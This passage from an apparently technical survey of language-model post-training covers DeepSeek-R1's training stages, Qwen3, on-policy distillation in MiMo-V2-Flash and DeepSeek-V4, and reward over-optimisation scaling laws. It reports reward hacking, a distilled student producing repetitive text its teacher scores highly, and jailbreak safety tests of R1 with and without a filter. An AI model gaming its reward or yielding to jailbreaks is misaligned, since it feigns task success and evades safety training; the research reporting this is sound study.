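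The fourth stage was reinforcement learning again, on reasoning problems and general requests together. The reasoning problems kept their rule-based rewards, while learned preference rewards returned for the general requests. For these, DeepSeek trained two reward models on ranked responses written by models, one for helpfulness with 66,000 prompts and one for harmlessness with 12,000. To compare responses, DeepSeek prompted an LLM judge to write its own answer before choosing between two others, so at least some of the preferences came from a model rather than people.

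Training with the helpfulness reward model led to reward hacking. In a run of about 700 steps, the reward kept rising while the policy's success rate on Codeforces problems fell. Stiennon and colleagues had seen the same pattern with summaries, but here the decline was in a skill the reward model wasn't meant to score, which is a good reason to add such a reward only late in training.

### What the stages changed

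| Benchmark | DeepSeek-V3 | R1-Zero | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 39.2 | 77.9 | 79.8 |
| CNMO 2024 (Chinese mathematics competition) | 43.2 | 88.1 | 78.8 |
| GPQA Diamond (postgraduate science) | 59.1 | 75.8 | 71.5 |
| LiveCodeBench | 36.2 | 50.0 | 65.9 |
| IFEval | 86.1 | 46.6 | 83.3 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 70.0 | 24.7 | 87.6 |

All three models share a base, so the differences come from post-training. R1 regained almost all the instruction-following ability that R1-Zero lacked and did much better in general conversation. But it scored lower than R1-Zero on the Chinese competition and on GPQA, so making the model pleasant to use weakened its reasoning somewhat.

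R1-Zero solved 17.1% of the hard programming problems in LiveCodeBench. The R1 checkpoints after each successive training stage solved 23.2%, 30.4%, 33.2% and 34.4%, so the last stage, which included preference rewards, added only 1.2 percentage points.

AIME 2024 took place before DeepSeek collected its pretraining text, so the exam's questions could have been in that text. The company removed passages that shared a ten-token sequence with test questions, but Guo and colleagues acknowledge that this filter cannot catch paraphrases. R1 solved 75% of AIME 2025, which was held after training. That is close to its 2024 score, so memorisation is unlikely to explain the earlier result.

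R1 uses many tokens to reach this accuracy. On a set of 2024 competition problems, it generated 8,793 tokens of reasoning on average and solved 61.8%, while GPT-4o generated 711 tokens and solved 24.7%. R1 used fewer than 7,000 tokens on easy problems and more than 18,000 on the hardest.

Training took 101,000 GPU-hours for R1-Zero and 41,000 for R1, and creating the SFT data took another 5,000. DeepSeek puts the total cost at $294,000, assuming a rental price of $2 per GPU-hour. This figure excludes the base model and the earlier experiments on smaller models.

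### Safety with and without the filter

DeepSeek's online service runs R1 behind a filter. If a user's message contains a word from a risk list, DeepSeek-V3 reviews the exchange and can withdraw the answer. People who download the weights don't get this filter, so Guo and colleagues tested R1 with and without it. They wrote 1,120 questions in Chinese and English about discrimination, crime, harm and ethics. They then attached "jailbreaks", instructions meant to bypass a model's safety training, from a collection of 2,232. GPT-4o judged whether each answer was safe, unsafe or a refusal.

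| Model | Unsafe, plain questions (%) | Unsafe, jailbreaks (%) | Refused, jailbreaks (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 9.0 | 12.1 | 79.8 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10.7 | 26.2 | 21.9 |
| GPT-4o | 22.0 | 30.4 | 57.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 17.6 | 36.4 | 8.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 25.2 | 85.9 | 1.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 with filter | 8.5 | 4.3 | 87.3 |

Without the filter, R1 gave unsafe answers to jailbreaks more than twice as often as DeepSeek-V3, which started from the same base model. The harmlessness reward in the last stage evidently did not offset whatever the rest of R1's training had weakened. The comparison with closed models is less exact because those models may also have been tested with filters.

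Guo and colleagues write that R1 handles questions about illegal behaviour exceptionally well. Their figures support this only for the filtered service, which gave unsafe answers to 6.6% of such questions. Without the filter, the model gave unsafe answers to 28.9%, the worst result of any system they tested.

Part of the problem is R1's visible reasoning. On HarmBench, a public safety test, unfiltered R1 scored 35 out of 100 when the judge saw both its reasoning and its answer, and 58 when the reasoning was hidden. DeepSeek-V3 scored 67. The researchers attribute R1's low score mostly to copyright questions, such as requests for song lyrics.

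### Distillation against reinforcement learning at 32 billion parameters

DeepSeek also fine-tuned six smaller Qwen and Llama models on the 800,000 examples from R1's third stage, without reinforcement learning. To test whether reinforcement learning would work as well for a smaller model, Guo and colleagues applied it to Qwen2.5-32B for more than 10,000 steps on mathematics, code and science problems.

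| Training of Qwen2.5-32B | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 47.0 | 91.6 | 55.0 | 40.2 |
| SFT on R1's examples | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |

The distilled model scored higher on every test, including by 25.6 points on AIME. This comparison is useful to a developer who already has R1's output, but it doesn't show that imitation is the better way to learn in general, because the examples exist only because DeepSeek had run reinforcement learning on a model twenty times the size. DeepSeek didn't apply reinforcement learning after distillation. It said that doing so could raise the scores substantially and left that work to others.

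### Qwen3: the same order, with a different third stage

In Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, one outside researcher describes R1 as "quite influential". Alibaba released Qwen3 a few months after R1, and according to *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), its largest models went through four training stages in the same order as R1.

| Stage | DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen3 |
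|---|---|---|
| First SFT | Rewritten R1-Zero reasoning | Filtered reasoning from QwQ-32B |
| Reasoning RL | About 80,000 prompts | 3,995 prompts |
| Second SFT | Restarts from the base model | Continues from the RL model |
| General RL | Rules and two preference reward models | Rules, a judge with reference answers, a preference reward model |

QwQ-32B, an earlier Alibaba model, had also learned to reason through reinforcement learning, so it served the same purpose as DeepSeek's R1-Zero. Alibaba removed problems that an ordinary assistant could solve without reasoning, and responses that were repetitive or appeared to be guesses. Alibaba kept this first stage as short as possible to leave the policy room to explore later.

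For reinforcement learning, Alibaba wanted the hardest problems that were still within the model's ability. Its problem set was about a twentieth the size of DeepSeek's. The 235-billion-parameter model's score on AIME 2024 rose from 70.1 to 85.1 in 170 steps of GRPO, so the model already had most of its ability on this test before this stage began.

Qwen3 departs from R1 in the third stage, called "thinking mode fusion". Alibaba wanted one model that could either reason at length or answer immediately. The reasoning examples came from the model's own correct responses to the first-stage problems, which preserved what it had just learned. The direct answers covered tasks such as translation and creative writing, and had an empty block where the reasoning would go. Users can choose the mode with a flag in the prompt. The model also learned to answer from unfinished reasoning without being trained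 to do so, which lets users limit the number of reasoning tokens.

The last stage covers more than 20 kinds of task. Rules check whether answers follow formats and instructions, and Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct compares answers with a reference where one exists. For open-ended requests, a reward model trained on human preference data scores the answers. Alibaba also let the policy use tools over several turns and learn from the results.

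Lambert notes that only the 32- and 235-billion-parameter models went through all four stages. Alibaba trained the six smaller ones by distillation. It first trained them on responses from a large Qwen3 model, then had them generate their own responses and adjusted their token probabilities towards the large model's. Distillation took a tenth of the GPU time of the four stages and gave better results, which agrees with DeepSeek's finding at 32 billion parameters.

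*Nanbeige4-3B Technical Report* (2025) describes a 3-billion-parameter model with a much larger cold start than DeepSeek-R1's. Its developers tested sets of 0.5 to 35 million examples, then used tens of millions. Small models may need more examples to imitate, since DeepSeek's small models had gained little from reinforcement learning alone.

Developers did not all settle on combining the two modes. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) notes that Alibaba's later "Thinking" versions of Qwen3 have no switch between modes. Lambert and Timbers record that DeepSeek moved in the opposite direction, combining both modes in its V3.1 model of August 2025. They also place Microsoft's MAI-Thinking-1, from June 2026, closer to R1 than to the newer recipes.

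### Long reasoning trained on preferences

The R1 and Qwen3 recipes added preference rewards after the policy had learned to reason on checkable problems. Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025), in *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*, asked whether a preference reward could train the reasoning itself. Models trained mainly on mathematics did poorly at everyday requests such as outlining an essay, and fell behind ordinary assistants on one chat benchmark.

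In their method, the policy writes out its reasoning and then a response, and a reward model trained on human preferences scores only the response. A kind of reasoning therefore becomes more common only if the responses that follow it score well. The researchers used about 7,500 real user prompts and models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. In most runs, they first taught the format with SFT on responses from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, which they had prompted to write a simulated chain of reasoning.

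For each reasoning model they trained a twin on the same data with the reasoning removed. The table gives average scores on three chat benchmarks after GRPO. (One of the three scales runs from −100 to 100, so averages can be negative.)

| Starting model | Before RL, no reasoning | After RL, no reasoning | After RL, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, with SFT | 7.1 | 32.1 | 35.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, with SFT | 12.0 | 31.0 | 34.7 |
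| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, with SFT | 18.5 | 35.8 | 44.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct, with SFT | 17.1 | 31.8 | 39.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, no SFT | −28.4 | 9.8 | 15.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, no SFT | −19.8 | 23.5 | 29.0 |

Reasoning helped in all six pairs, by 3 to 8 points. Ordinary reinforcement learning against the reward model helped much more, adding 15 to 25 points to the models that had been through SFT. The advantage of reasoning was less consistent outside chat. With reasoning, the Llama base model with SFT dropped from 84.2 to 80.9 on creative writing, and its Qwen counterpart dropped from 72.8 to 67.3 on a version of MMLU.

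The best of these models beat GPT-4o on two of the three chat benchmarks but lost on the third, 22.9 to 32.1. LLM judges scored these benchmarks, as they did Zephyr's, so part of the gain could come from style.

Bhaskar and colleagues also report that the Llama base model, trained on only 7,000 prompts without SFT, outperformed Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, whose training pipeline used more than 25 million examples. The base model trained this way had the higher chat average, 15.6 to 10.1, but Meta's model scored higher over all seven benchmarks, 30.8 to 28.7. The count of 7,000 prompts also does not include the preference data used to train the reward model.

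## MiMo-V2-Flash and DeepSeek-V4 (2026): specialist models combined by distillation

DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 both finished with reinforcement learning on many kinds of task at once. Balancing the tasks became harder as developers added agent tasks, in which a model edits files, runs commands or searches the web over many turns. The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), from the Chinese company Xiaomi, describes a "see-saw" effect, where training that improves one skill makes another worse. DeepSeek likewise reports in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) that mixing tasks in one reinforcement learning stage often degrades performance.

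DeepSeek's V3.2 model, from December 2025, had trained skills separately for part of the process. According to Lambert and Timbers, DeepSeek trained six specialists by reinforcement learning, used SFT to train a single model on their outputs, and then ran GRPO on that model with a mixture of tasks. This last stage still trained all the skills together. Microsoft's MAI-Thinking-1 follows much the same plan with three specialists.

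Xiaomi released MiMo-V2-Flash in January 2026, and DeepSeek released V4 in April. Both companies again started with specialist models, but combined them by on-policy distillation. A single student model generates responses, and the specialists, as its teachers, provide feedback on each token.

### Guidance on the student's own text

SFT on a teacher's outputs trains the student to continue text that the teacher wrote, but in use the student has to continue its own text, including its mistakes. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) gives the example of a student that makes an error partway through a math solution. The teacher's own solution is little help there, because the teacher never reached that point. In on-policy distillation, the training code gives the teacher the student's flawed partial solution and records the teacher's probabilities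 for the next token.

An older result about imitation learning suggests why this matters more for long responses. When a learner copies an expert with a small error at each step, each mistake can lead to situations the expert's examples never covered. In the worst case, the total error grows with the square of the number of steps, so a response ten times as long could accumulate a hundred times as much error. Asking the expert about the situations the learner reaches slows this growth, provided the expert can recover from the learner's mistakes. Song and Zheng warn that even a capable teacher can give misleading guidance after a student's error.

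### Xiaomi's teachers

MiMo-V2-Flash has 309 billion parameters and uses 15 billion of them for each token. Xiaomi pretrained it on 27 trillion tokens. Post-training started with SFT on millions of examples, with responses generated by Xiaomi's own specialised checkpoints. Xiaomi then trained separate teacher models for mathematics, general reasoning, safety, coding, search and other tool use, mostly by reinforcement learning.

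For tasks with checkable answers, Xiaomi set rewards by combining programs with an LLM judge that compared the response with a known solution. For helpfulness and safety, the judge used a reference answer and a rubric, a written list of what a good response should contain.

For the agent tasks, Xiaomi built 150,000 search problems, 120,000 coding tasks and 50,000 tasks with other tools. Many of the coding tasks came from real bug reports on GitHub. The model could run commands, edit files and declare the job finished, and its reward depended on unit tests. Each coding task needed a working copy of the project, and Xiaomi's automatic setup succeeded for 70% of them, across eight programming languages. Xiaomi could run more than 10,000 of these environments at once. For web pages, a vision model scored a video of the page in use, because it reported things that weren't there when given still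 screenshots.

Xiaomi also found that reinforcement learning on coding tasks improved mathematics, general reasoning and other agent skills. Training one skill therefore does not always weaken others, although it may do so late in training or with some combinations of skills.

### The advantage of one token

In the third stage, the student writes a response to a prompt, and the training code sends it to the teacher for that prompt's domain. The advantage of the token $y_t$ is

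$$A_t = \log \frac{\pi_{\text{teacher}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})} + \alpha A_{\text{outcome}}$$

where $y_{<t}$ is the response so far. The log-ratio has the same form as InstructGPT's KL penalty, with a specialist teacher in place of the reference model. $A_{\text{outcome}}$ is an ordinary advantage based on the whole response, such as GRPO's, and α sets its weight.

Suppose the student is rearranging an equation and the next token must be a plus or a minus sign. The student gives each a probability of 50%, while the teacher gives plus 90% and minus 10%. If the student writes plus, the log-ratio is log(0.9/0.5) = +0.59, and training makes plus more likely at that point. If it writes minus, the log-ratio is log(0.1/0.5) = −1.61, and training makes minus less likely.

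Averaged over the student's choices, the log-ratio is 0.5 × 0.59 − 0.5 × 1.61 = −0.51. This is minus the KL divergence of the student from the teacher, so maximising the advantage brings the student's probabilities closer to the teacher's. Researchers call this divergence the reverse KL because it averages over the student's tokens. It penalises the student more for generating tokens to which the teacher assigns low probability than for leaving out tokens the teacher might generate.

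Under GRPO alone, a wrong sign on line three of a long solution is penalized no more than the correct lines around it. A teacher model can penalize that specific token. But matching the teacher doesn't directly train the student to surpass it. The outcome term rewards correct answers even when the teacher would have written something different.

### What the student kept and lost

Xiaomi compared the student before and after distillation with the best teacher for each benchmark. "Self" means the best teacher was the student's own starting checkpoint.

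| Benchmark | Before | Best teacher | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 89.3 | 93.9 (RL) | 94.1 |
| HMMT, February 2025 (competition mathematics) | 76.9 | 82.6 (RL) | 84.4 |
| LiveCodeBench | 77.5 | 82.6 (RL) | 83.2 |
| GPQA Diamond | 84.9 | 84.9 (self) | 84.3 |
| Arena-Hard, hard prompts | 50.0 | 50.0 (self) | 54.1 |
| Arena-Hard, creative writing | 90.1 | 90.1 (self) | 86.2 |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing software) | 67.8 | 74.2 (RL) | 73.4 |
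| Tau2-Bench (customer service with tools) | 75.9 | 79.6 (RL) | 80.3 |
| BrowseComp (web research) | 42.5 | 51.7 (SFT) | 45.4 |

The student matched or beat its best teacher on eight of the twelve benchmarks that Xiaomi reports. On AIME it scored slightly higher than the teacher, and on SWE-bench Verified it closed 5.6 points of the 6.4-point gap between its starting score and the teacher's.

These results don't support Xiaomi's broader claim that the method preserves the strongest teacher's performance in every domain. On BrowseComp, the student gained only 2.9 of a possible 9.2 points. Its creative writing score fell by 3.9 points, even though the best teacher there was its own starting checkpoint. Training in other domains probably caused that loss, which would make it a small example of the see-saw that Xiaomi set out to remove.

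Xiaomi tested the method against its alternatives in a later paper, *MOPD* (2026), named after the abbreviation for multi-teacher on-policy distillation. The experiment used Qwen3-30B-A3B, a 30-billion-parameter model, and compared five ways of combining skills:

- training on all domains in one reinforcement learning run
- training on one domain after another
- fine-tuning on the teachers' responses
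- combining the teachers' weights
- on-policy distillation from the teachers

Distillation scored highest overall, 5.5 points ahead of the next method on a normalised scale, and closed 91–95% of the gap between student and teacher in every domain. This comparison is better evidence for the method than the MiMo-V2-Flash scores because all five approaches started from the same model, but it still comes from the company that proposed the method.

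### DeepSeek-V4: matching every token in the vocabulary

DeepSeek released V4 in two sizes. The larger, V4-Pro, has 1.6 trillion parameters and uses 49 billion for each token. DeepSeek trained specialists in domains such as mathematics, coding, agent tasks and instruction-following, each with SFT and then GRPO. It also trained separate specialists for different amounts of reasoning by changing the length penalty and the maximum length. It then distilled more than ten specialists into one model with three settings: no reasoning, long reasoning and longer reasoning. On a mathematics competition from February 2026, V4-Pro scored 31.7 without reasoning and 95.2 at the highest setting.

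DeepSeek kept most of V3.2's pipeline but replaced the mixed reinforcement learning stage entirely with distillation. The student minimises a weighted sum of its KL divergences from the teachers:

$$\text{loss} = \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_i)$$

Here $\pi_i$ is teacher $i$ and $w_i$ is its weight, which usually reflects the importance of its domain. Unlike Xiaomi's formula, this loss does not include an outcome reward.

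The two companies also calculate the divergence differently. Xiaomi compares the models only on the token the student wrote. In the example with the plus and minus signs, this gives either +0.59 or −1.61, with an average of −0.51. The errors cancel out over many samples, but DeepSeek writes that the high variance of such estimates often makes training unstable. It therefore compares the probabilities of every token in the vocabulary at each position, which gives the exact divergence of 0.51 whichever sign the student writes.

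Comparing the whole vocabulary also shows which alternatives the teacher prefers. Song and Zheng explain that lowering the probability of a bad token does not identify a good replacement. Suppose the student gives 60% to "add", 39% to "subtract" and 1% to "factor", and the teacher strongly prefers "factor". If the student writes "add" and training suppresses it, most of the upward push goes to "subtract", the student's next most likely choice. Matching the whole vocabulary uses the teacher's preference for "factor" in the same update. The effect is limited at first because the reverse KL weights each token by the student's own probability, which is only 1% for "factor".

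DeepSeek's vocabulary has more than 100,000 tokens, so storing every teacher's probabilities at every position for the exact calculation would take too much space. DeepSeek instead stores the output of each teacher's last internal layer and reconstructs the probabilities when the student needs them. It also sorts the training examples by teacher, so that only one teacher's output layer needs to be in GPU memory at a time.

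It is unclear whether the extra precision is worth this effort. In *MOPD*, Xiaomi found that scoring the sampled token worked about as well as comparing the models on a short list of likely tokens. That test didn't cover the full vocabulary, and a method that is stable at 30 billion parameters could become unstable at 1.6 trillion. But DeepSeek doesn't compare the two calculations to support its argument.

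DeepSeek also published no scores for V4's individual teachers, for the student before distillation, or for a version that kept mixed reinforcement learning. V4-Pro scored 93.5 on LiveCodeBench and 80.6 on SWE-bench Verified, so the recipe can produce a strong model, but without those comparisons it is unclear how much distillation contributed. V4-Pro also started from a different base model, which scored 55.2 on SimpleQA Verified, a test of factual knowledge, compared with 28.3 for V3.2's base model.

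### The policy as its own judge

DeepSeek also stopped using reward models that return only a number. R1's last stage used two of them, and the one for helpfulness led to reward hacking. For tasks that no program can check, V4's specialists learned from a generative reward model, a language model that reasons in writing about a response before scoring it.

The judge works from a rubric. If a user asks for a condolence letter to a colleague, the criteria might be that the letter keeps to the requested length and doesn't talk mainly about the writer. An InstructGPT-style reward model would have to learn such standards from thousands of comparisons, whereas a generative model can read them in its prompt and apply reasoning it learned elsewhere.

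V4's policy judges its own responses. DeepSeek used reinforcement learning to train it in both writing and judging, so better reasoning should improve both. MiMo-V2-Flash's teachers also learned from rubrics, but Xiaomi describes their judge only as an advanced language model.

DeepSeek says this approach needs "only a minimal set of diverse human annotations" and performs better than the older method. It gives no comparison with a conventional reward model, and does not say how many annotations it used or how often the judge agrees with people. The last omission matters because the policy and the judge share the same faults, so the network's own scores would not reveal a bias towards, say, long answers.

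DeepSeek's test of Chinese writing, a task with no checkable answer, is the closest thing to outside evidence. V4-Pro won 62.7% of comparisons with Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro on everyday writing tasks and lost 34.1%. In creative writing, it won 77.5% of comparisons on quality. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 beat V4-Pro on the hardest prompts, which had complicated constraints or several turns. These results suggest that the new reward at least did not seriously harm the model's writing, but a different base model and new data could also explain them.

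### Other ways to combine skills

Lambert and Timbers describe several recipes from the same months, and not all of them used specialist teachers.

| Model | Date | How the developer combined skills |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | SFT on specialists' outputs, then mixed RL |
| MiMo-V2-Flash | January 2026 | Distillation from about six teachers |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | Joint RL on text and images |
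| GLM-5 | February 2026 | RL for reasoning, then agents, then general use |
| DeepSeek-V4 | April 2026 | Distillation from more than ten teachers |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | June 2026 | Two iterations of distillation from more than ten teachers |

Nvidia returned to repeated rounds with Nemotron 3 Ultra. After the first distillation, it refreshed the teachers and distilled from them again. Xiaomi had proposed such a cycle, in which the combined student is trained with specialised reinforcement learning to produce better teachers. Llama 3.1's training had also carried improvements from one round to the next, but through new responses and human comparisons rather than teachers' token probabilities.

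After SFT on text alone, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 went through one joint stage of reinforcement learning on coding, vision, reasoning and agent tasks, the approach that Xiaomi and DeepSeek were trying to avoid. Z.ai's GLM-5 learned its skills in sequence. This can make a model lose earlier skills, and Z.ai added distillation across the stages, presumably to prevent that.

*MOPD-Router* (2026), a September paper on choosing a teacher for each prompt, lists GLM-5 among the models that used multi-teacher on-policy distillation. The disagreement with Lambert and Timbers may be over what to call distillation from a model's own earlier stages. The list also includes the later Kimi K3, so Moonshot appears to have adopted the method after K2.5.

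Distillation is attractive partly for organisational reasons. Lambert and Timbers point out that separate teams can train specialists in parallel, using methods they already understand. A company could therefore prefer distillation even if a carefully balanced joint training run would produce an equally good model.

### Unequal shares and unfamiliar problems

A student can learn some skills much less completely than others even when every prompt goes to the right teacher. *Open-MOPD* (2026) found this in tests with SmolLM3-3B, a 3-billion-parameter model, and prompts whose domains were already known. The paper traced the gap partly to response length, because a loss summed over tokens gives more weight to domains with long responses. If half the prompts are mathematics problems with 10,000-token responses and the other half are instructions with 500-token responses, mathematics supplies about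 95% of the tokens. Xiaomi's published loss for MiMo-V2-Flash divides by the length of each response, which should limit this effect.

Distillation can also transfer a teacher's skills less fully to problems unlike those in training. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization Limitation of On-Policy Distillation for Post-RL Consolidation*, first tested this with a very small model and arithmetic problems of controlled length. They pretrained the model on problems with 2 to 10 operations, then trained a teacher by reinforcement learning on problems with 11 to 14. A distilled student recovered 93–96% of the teacher's improvement on these longer problems, but only 76–86% on problems with 15 to 17 operations, which neither model had trained on.

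The researchers then trained Qwen3-8B on standard mathematics datasets. The table shows average changes from the starting model on three harder competitions.

| Training | Change (points) |
|---|---|
| RL on one dataset (the teachers) | −11.4 |
| Distillation from one of these teachers | −8.6 |
| Mixed RL on several datasets | −15.7 |
| Distillation from several of these teachers | −11.2 |
| Distillation from Qwen3-32B | −3.0 |

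Students of a single teacher kept about 97% of their teachers' scores on the easier tests, so a developer who looked only at those would have missed the decline. Distillation did less harm than mixed reinforcement learning. The last row is the most informative because the student got worse at the hard competitions even though Qwen3-32B was generally better at them than the student was.

The size of the other losses depends partly on how the researchers sorted the benchmarks. They counted a benchmark as unfamiliar if any of the three specialist teachers kept 97% or less of the starting model's score, so at least one teacher lost ground on every unfamiliar benchmark. They did not use Qwen3-32B in the sorting.

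Broader data prevented this forgetting. A student of Qwen3-32B beat the starting model on all five tests when 10% of the prompts came from a more varied collection and the other 90% from GSM8K. In another experiment, the researchers added coding prompts on which the starting model acted as the teacher. This raised the student's AIME 2025 score by 6.7 points to 67.5 and lowered its GSM8K score by only 0.2 points. A developer with as much varied data as Xiaomi or DeepSeek may therefore see much less forgetting than the experiments with narrower data suggest.

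Combining two skills in one task proved harder. Wang and colleagues distilled one teacher's coding and another's handling of long documents into the same student. The student improved on separate tests of each skill, but its score on questions about long code files stayed at 44%. The teachers scored 50% and 58% on those questions, and a model trained by mixed reinforcement learning scored 46%. Over three such combinations, distilled students averaged 24% below the best teacher, compared with 26% below for mixed reinforcement learning.

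The researchers did not tune either method's mixture of tasks. The order also reversed in a small arithmetic experiment, where distilled students levelled off at 80–90% on combined operations and mixed reinforcement learning eventually overtook them, possibly because a checker can reward an answer that no teacher would have given.

### Which teachers work best

The teacher with the highest score does not always produce the best student. Song and Zheng cite pretraining experiments in which a student of fixed size and training budget improved as its teacher got stronger, but only up to a point, after which it got worse. How a developer trains the teacher may also matter.

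In *TRAIN4MERGE*, Huang, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained pairs of teachers from Qwen3.5-9B, one by SFT and one by reinforcement learning, and chose checkpoints with similar scores. Each student started from the same model. On MobileWorld, a test of operating phone apps, they also tried a teacher trained by SFT and then reinforcement learning.

| Teacher's training | Teacher (%) | Student (%) | Distance from the starting model |
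|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 22.8 | 19.9 | 2.27 |
| SFT, then RL | 23.4 | 21.4 | 1.77 |
| RL | 23.4 | 24.2 | 0.53 |

The starting model scored 17.7%. The distance measures how far training moved each teacher's weights, and the teachers whose weights moved least produced the best students. Huang and colleagues suggest that distillation changes a student only slightly, so a nearby teacher is easier to match. This explanation fits Xiaomi's finding in *MOPD* that teachers with the same origin as the student are critical for stable training.

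The evidence is fairly thin. The MobileWorld result rests on 351 attempts per model, and the best and worst students differ by only 15 successes. The researchers also picked each student's best checkpoint by its score on the same test. Students of reinforcement-learning teachers led in two other domains, but by less than a point in each. When three teachers trained one student together, the reinforcement-learning teachers produced a higher average score than the SFT teachers, 60.0% against 59.0%, but the SFT teachers' student did better on geometry problems.

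The idea might also explain Xiaomi's poor result on BrowseComp, where the best teacher was the only one in Xiaomi's table trained by SFT. DeepSeek trained its specialists with SFT and then reinforcement learning, as in the middle row of the MobileWorld table. It has not published their scores, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of their performance V4 recovered.

### When the teacher's signal goes wrong

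In on-policy distillation, the teacher acts much like a reward model because it scores text the student wrote. *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation* (Cui, Yan and colleagues, 2026; a different group from UltraFeedback's) found that the student can over-optimise this score too.

The researchers first looked at a case where distillation worked, raising a 1.5-billion-parameter student's accuracy on three years of AIME problems from 20.9% to 37.1%, close to its teacher's 39.3%. But when they sampled hundreds of responses to each problem, the student before distillation solved every problem that the distilled one did. Distillation had made correct answers more frequent, but it hadn't helped the student solve any problem it couldn't already solve sometimes. The result covers only small models and one competition, so it doesn't rule out new abilities elsewhere.

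In a second case, Qwen3-4B taught the base version of Qwen3-1.7B, which had not been through SFT. After distillation, 99.4% of the student's responses hit the length limit and 38% were severely repetitive. Only 2.1% of the teacher's own responses hit the limit, and none were severely repetitive. Yet the teacher assigned relatively high probabilities to the student's long, repetitive text, perhaps because the next repetition is easy to predict once a passage starts repeating. The student's accuracy rose from 0.2% to 5.4%, so accuracy alone would not have revealed the failure. A small KL penalty towards the starting model did not prevent it.

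Leaving out responses that reached the length limit reduced the repetition and raised average accuracy by 3.1 points. Starting with SFT also helped, because the student then produced less repetitive text for the teacher to reward. MiMo-V2-Flash underwent SFT on millions of examples before its teachers scored its responses.

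## The KL penalty across the pipelines

InstructGPT and Llama 2-Chat subtract a KL penalty from the reward, DPO builds one into its loss, and OLMo 3's reinforcement learning has none. Lambert notes that the usual reason for the penalty is that the reward is only a proxy for what people want.

### Measuring over-optimisation

Measuring how far a policy can safely move from its starting point takes many human comparisons, because the policy has to be evaluated again at each distance. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) avoided this by using a reward model in place of people. They treated the scores of InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model, the "gold" model, as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, then trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on 90% of those pairs.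 Finally, they optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against a proxy and scored its responses with both the proxy and the gold model.

The proxy's scores kept rising, while the gold scores rose at first and then fell. One of the test prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The researchers sampled several answers and kept the one that the proxy scored highest. With 10 samples the winner was "A sponge", which scored 0.23 with the proxy and 0.48 with the gold model. With 100 samples the winner was a description of a tornado, which scored 0.90 with the proxy and −0.34 with the gold model. (Single prompts are noisy. With 30,000 samples the winner described a pothole and had a gold score of 0.55, so the pattern is clear only in averages.)

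Gao and colleagues fitted formulas to these averages. Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence between the policy and its starting point. The gold score is then approximately

$$R_{\text{best of } n}(d) = d\,(p - q\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(p - q \log d)$$

where $p$ and $q$ are constants fitted separately for each method. (The paper calls them α and β, but this β is not the penalty's coefficient.) The constant $p$ reflects how much the gold score gains from optimisation early on, and $q$ reflects how quickly over-optimisation eats into the gain.

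With $p = 0.6$ and $q = 0.2$, the formula for reinforcement learning gives a gold score of 1.29 at a KL divergence of 16, where $d$ is 4. The score peaks at 1.48 when the divergence is about 55, then falls to 1.24 at 144. At 400 it is almost zero, about the same as before training.

The researchers chose the best-of-$n$ formula using up to 1,000 samples per prompt, and it then correctly predicted results for up to 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller $q$, so the policy could diverge further before its gold score fell. More comparisons also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 were barely better than chance. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from training than the 1.2-billion-parameter one, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence.

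These experiments don't account for error in the gold model. It imperfectly captures labellers' preferences, so a policy that scores well on it may still disappoint people.

### A penalty that works like early stopping

Most of the reinforcement learning runs in the study had no KL penalty. In a separate experiment, Gao and colleagues trained policies with penalties of several strengths and found that the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved. For example, a penalised policy with a KL divergence of 30 scored no better than an unpenalised one had at 30, before further training made it worse. The penalty made the policy settle earlier, much as stopping the run would have. At a given divergence, the penalty raised the proxy score but not the gold score.

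Ouyang and colleagues had found that people rated InstructGPT poorly without a penalty and best with a coefficient of about 0.01 to 0.02. This is compatible with Gao and colleagues' result, because if every run lasts equally long, an unpenalised policy can go past its peak while a moderately penalised one stops near it. Developers could stop at the peak without a penalty if they could measure true quality throughout training, but human evaluations are too slow and expensive for that. Gao and colleagues warn that their result may be particularly sensitive to the training settings. PPO's clipping already slowed their policies, and they did not know why the clipping seemed to cause less over-optimisation than an explicit penalty.

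Later work extended the finding to methods without PPO. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied DPO and similar losses, using GPT-4's judgments in place of the gold scores. The formula for reinforcement learning fitted these results too, with half the error of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence. Removing the separate reward model, as DPO does, therefore doesn't prevent over-optimisation. Correcting the loss for response length didn't prevent it either, and may have made it worse.

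Rejection sampling has no explicit penalty, but the number of samples limits how far it can go. Choosing the best of $n$ responses gives a KL divergence from the original policy of

$$\log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

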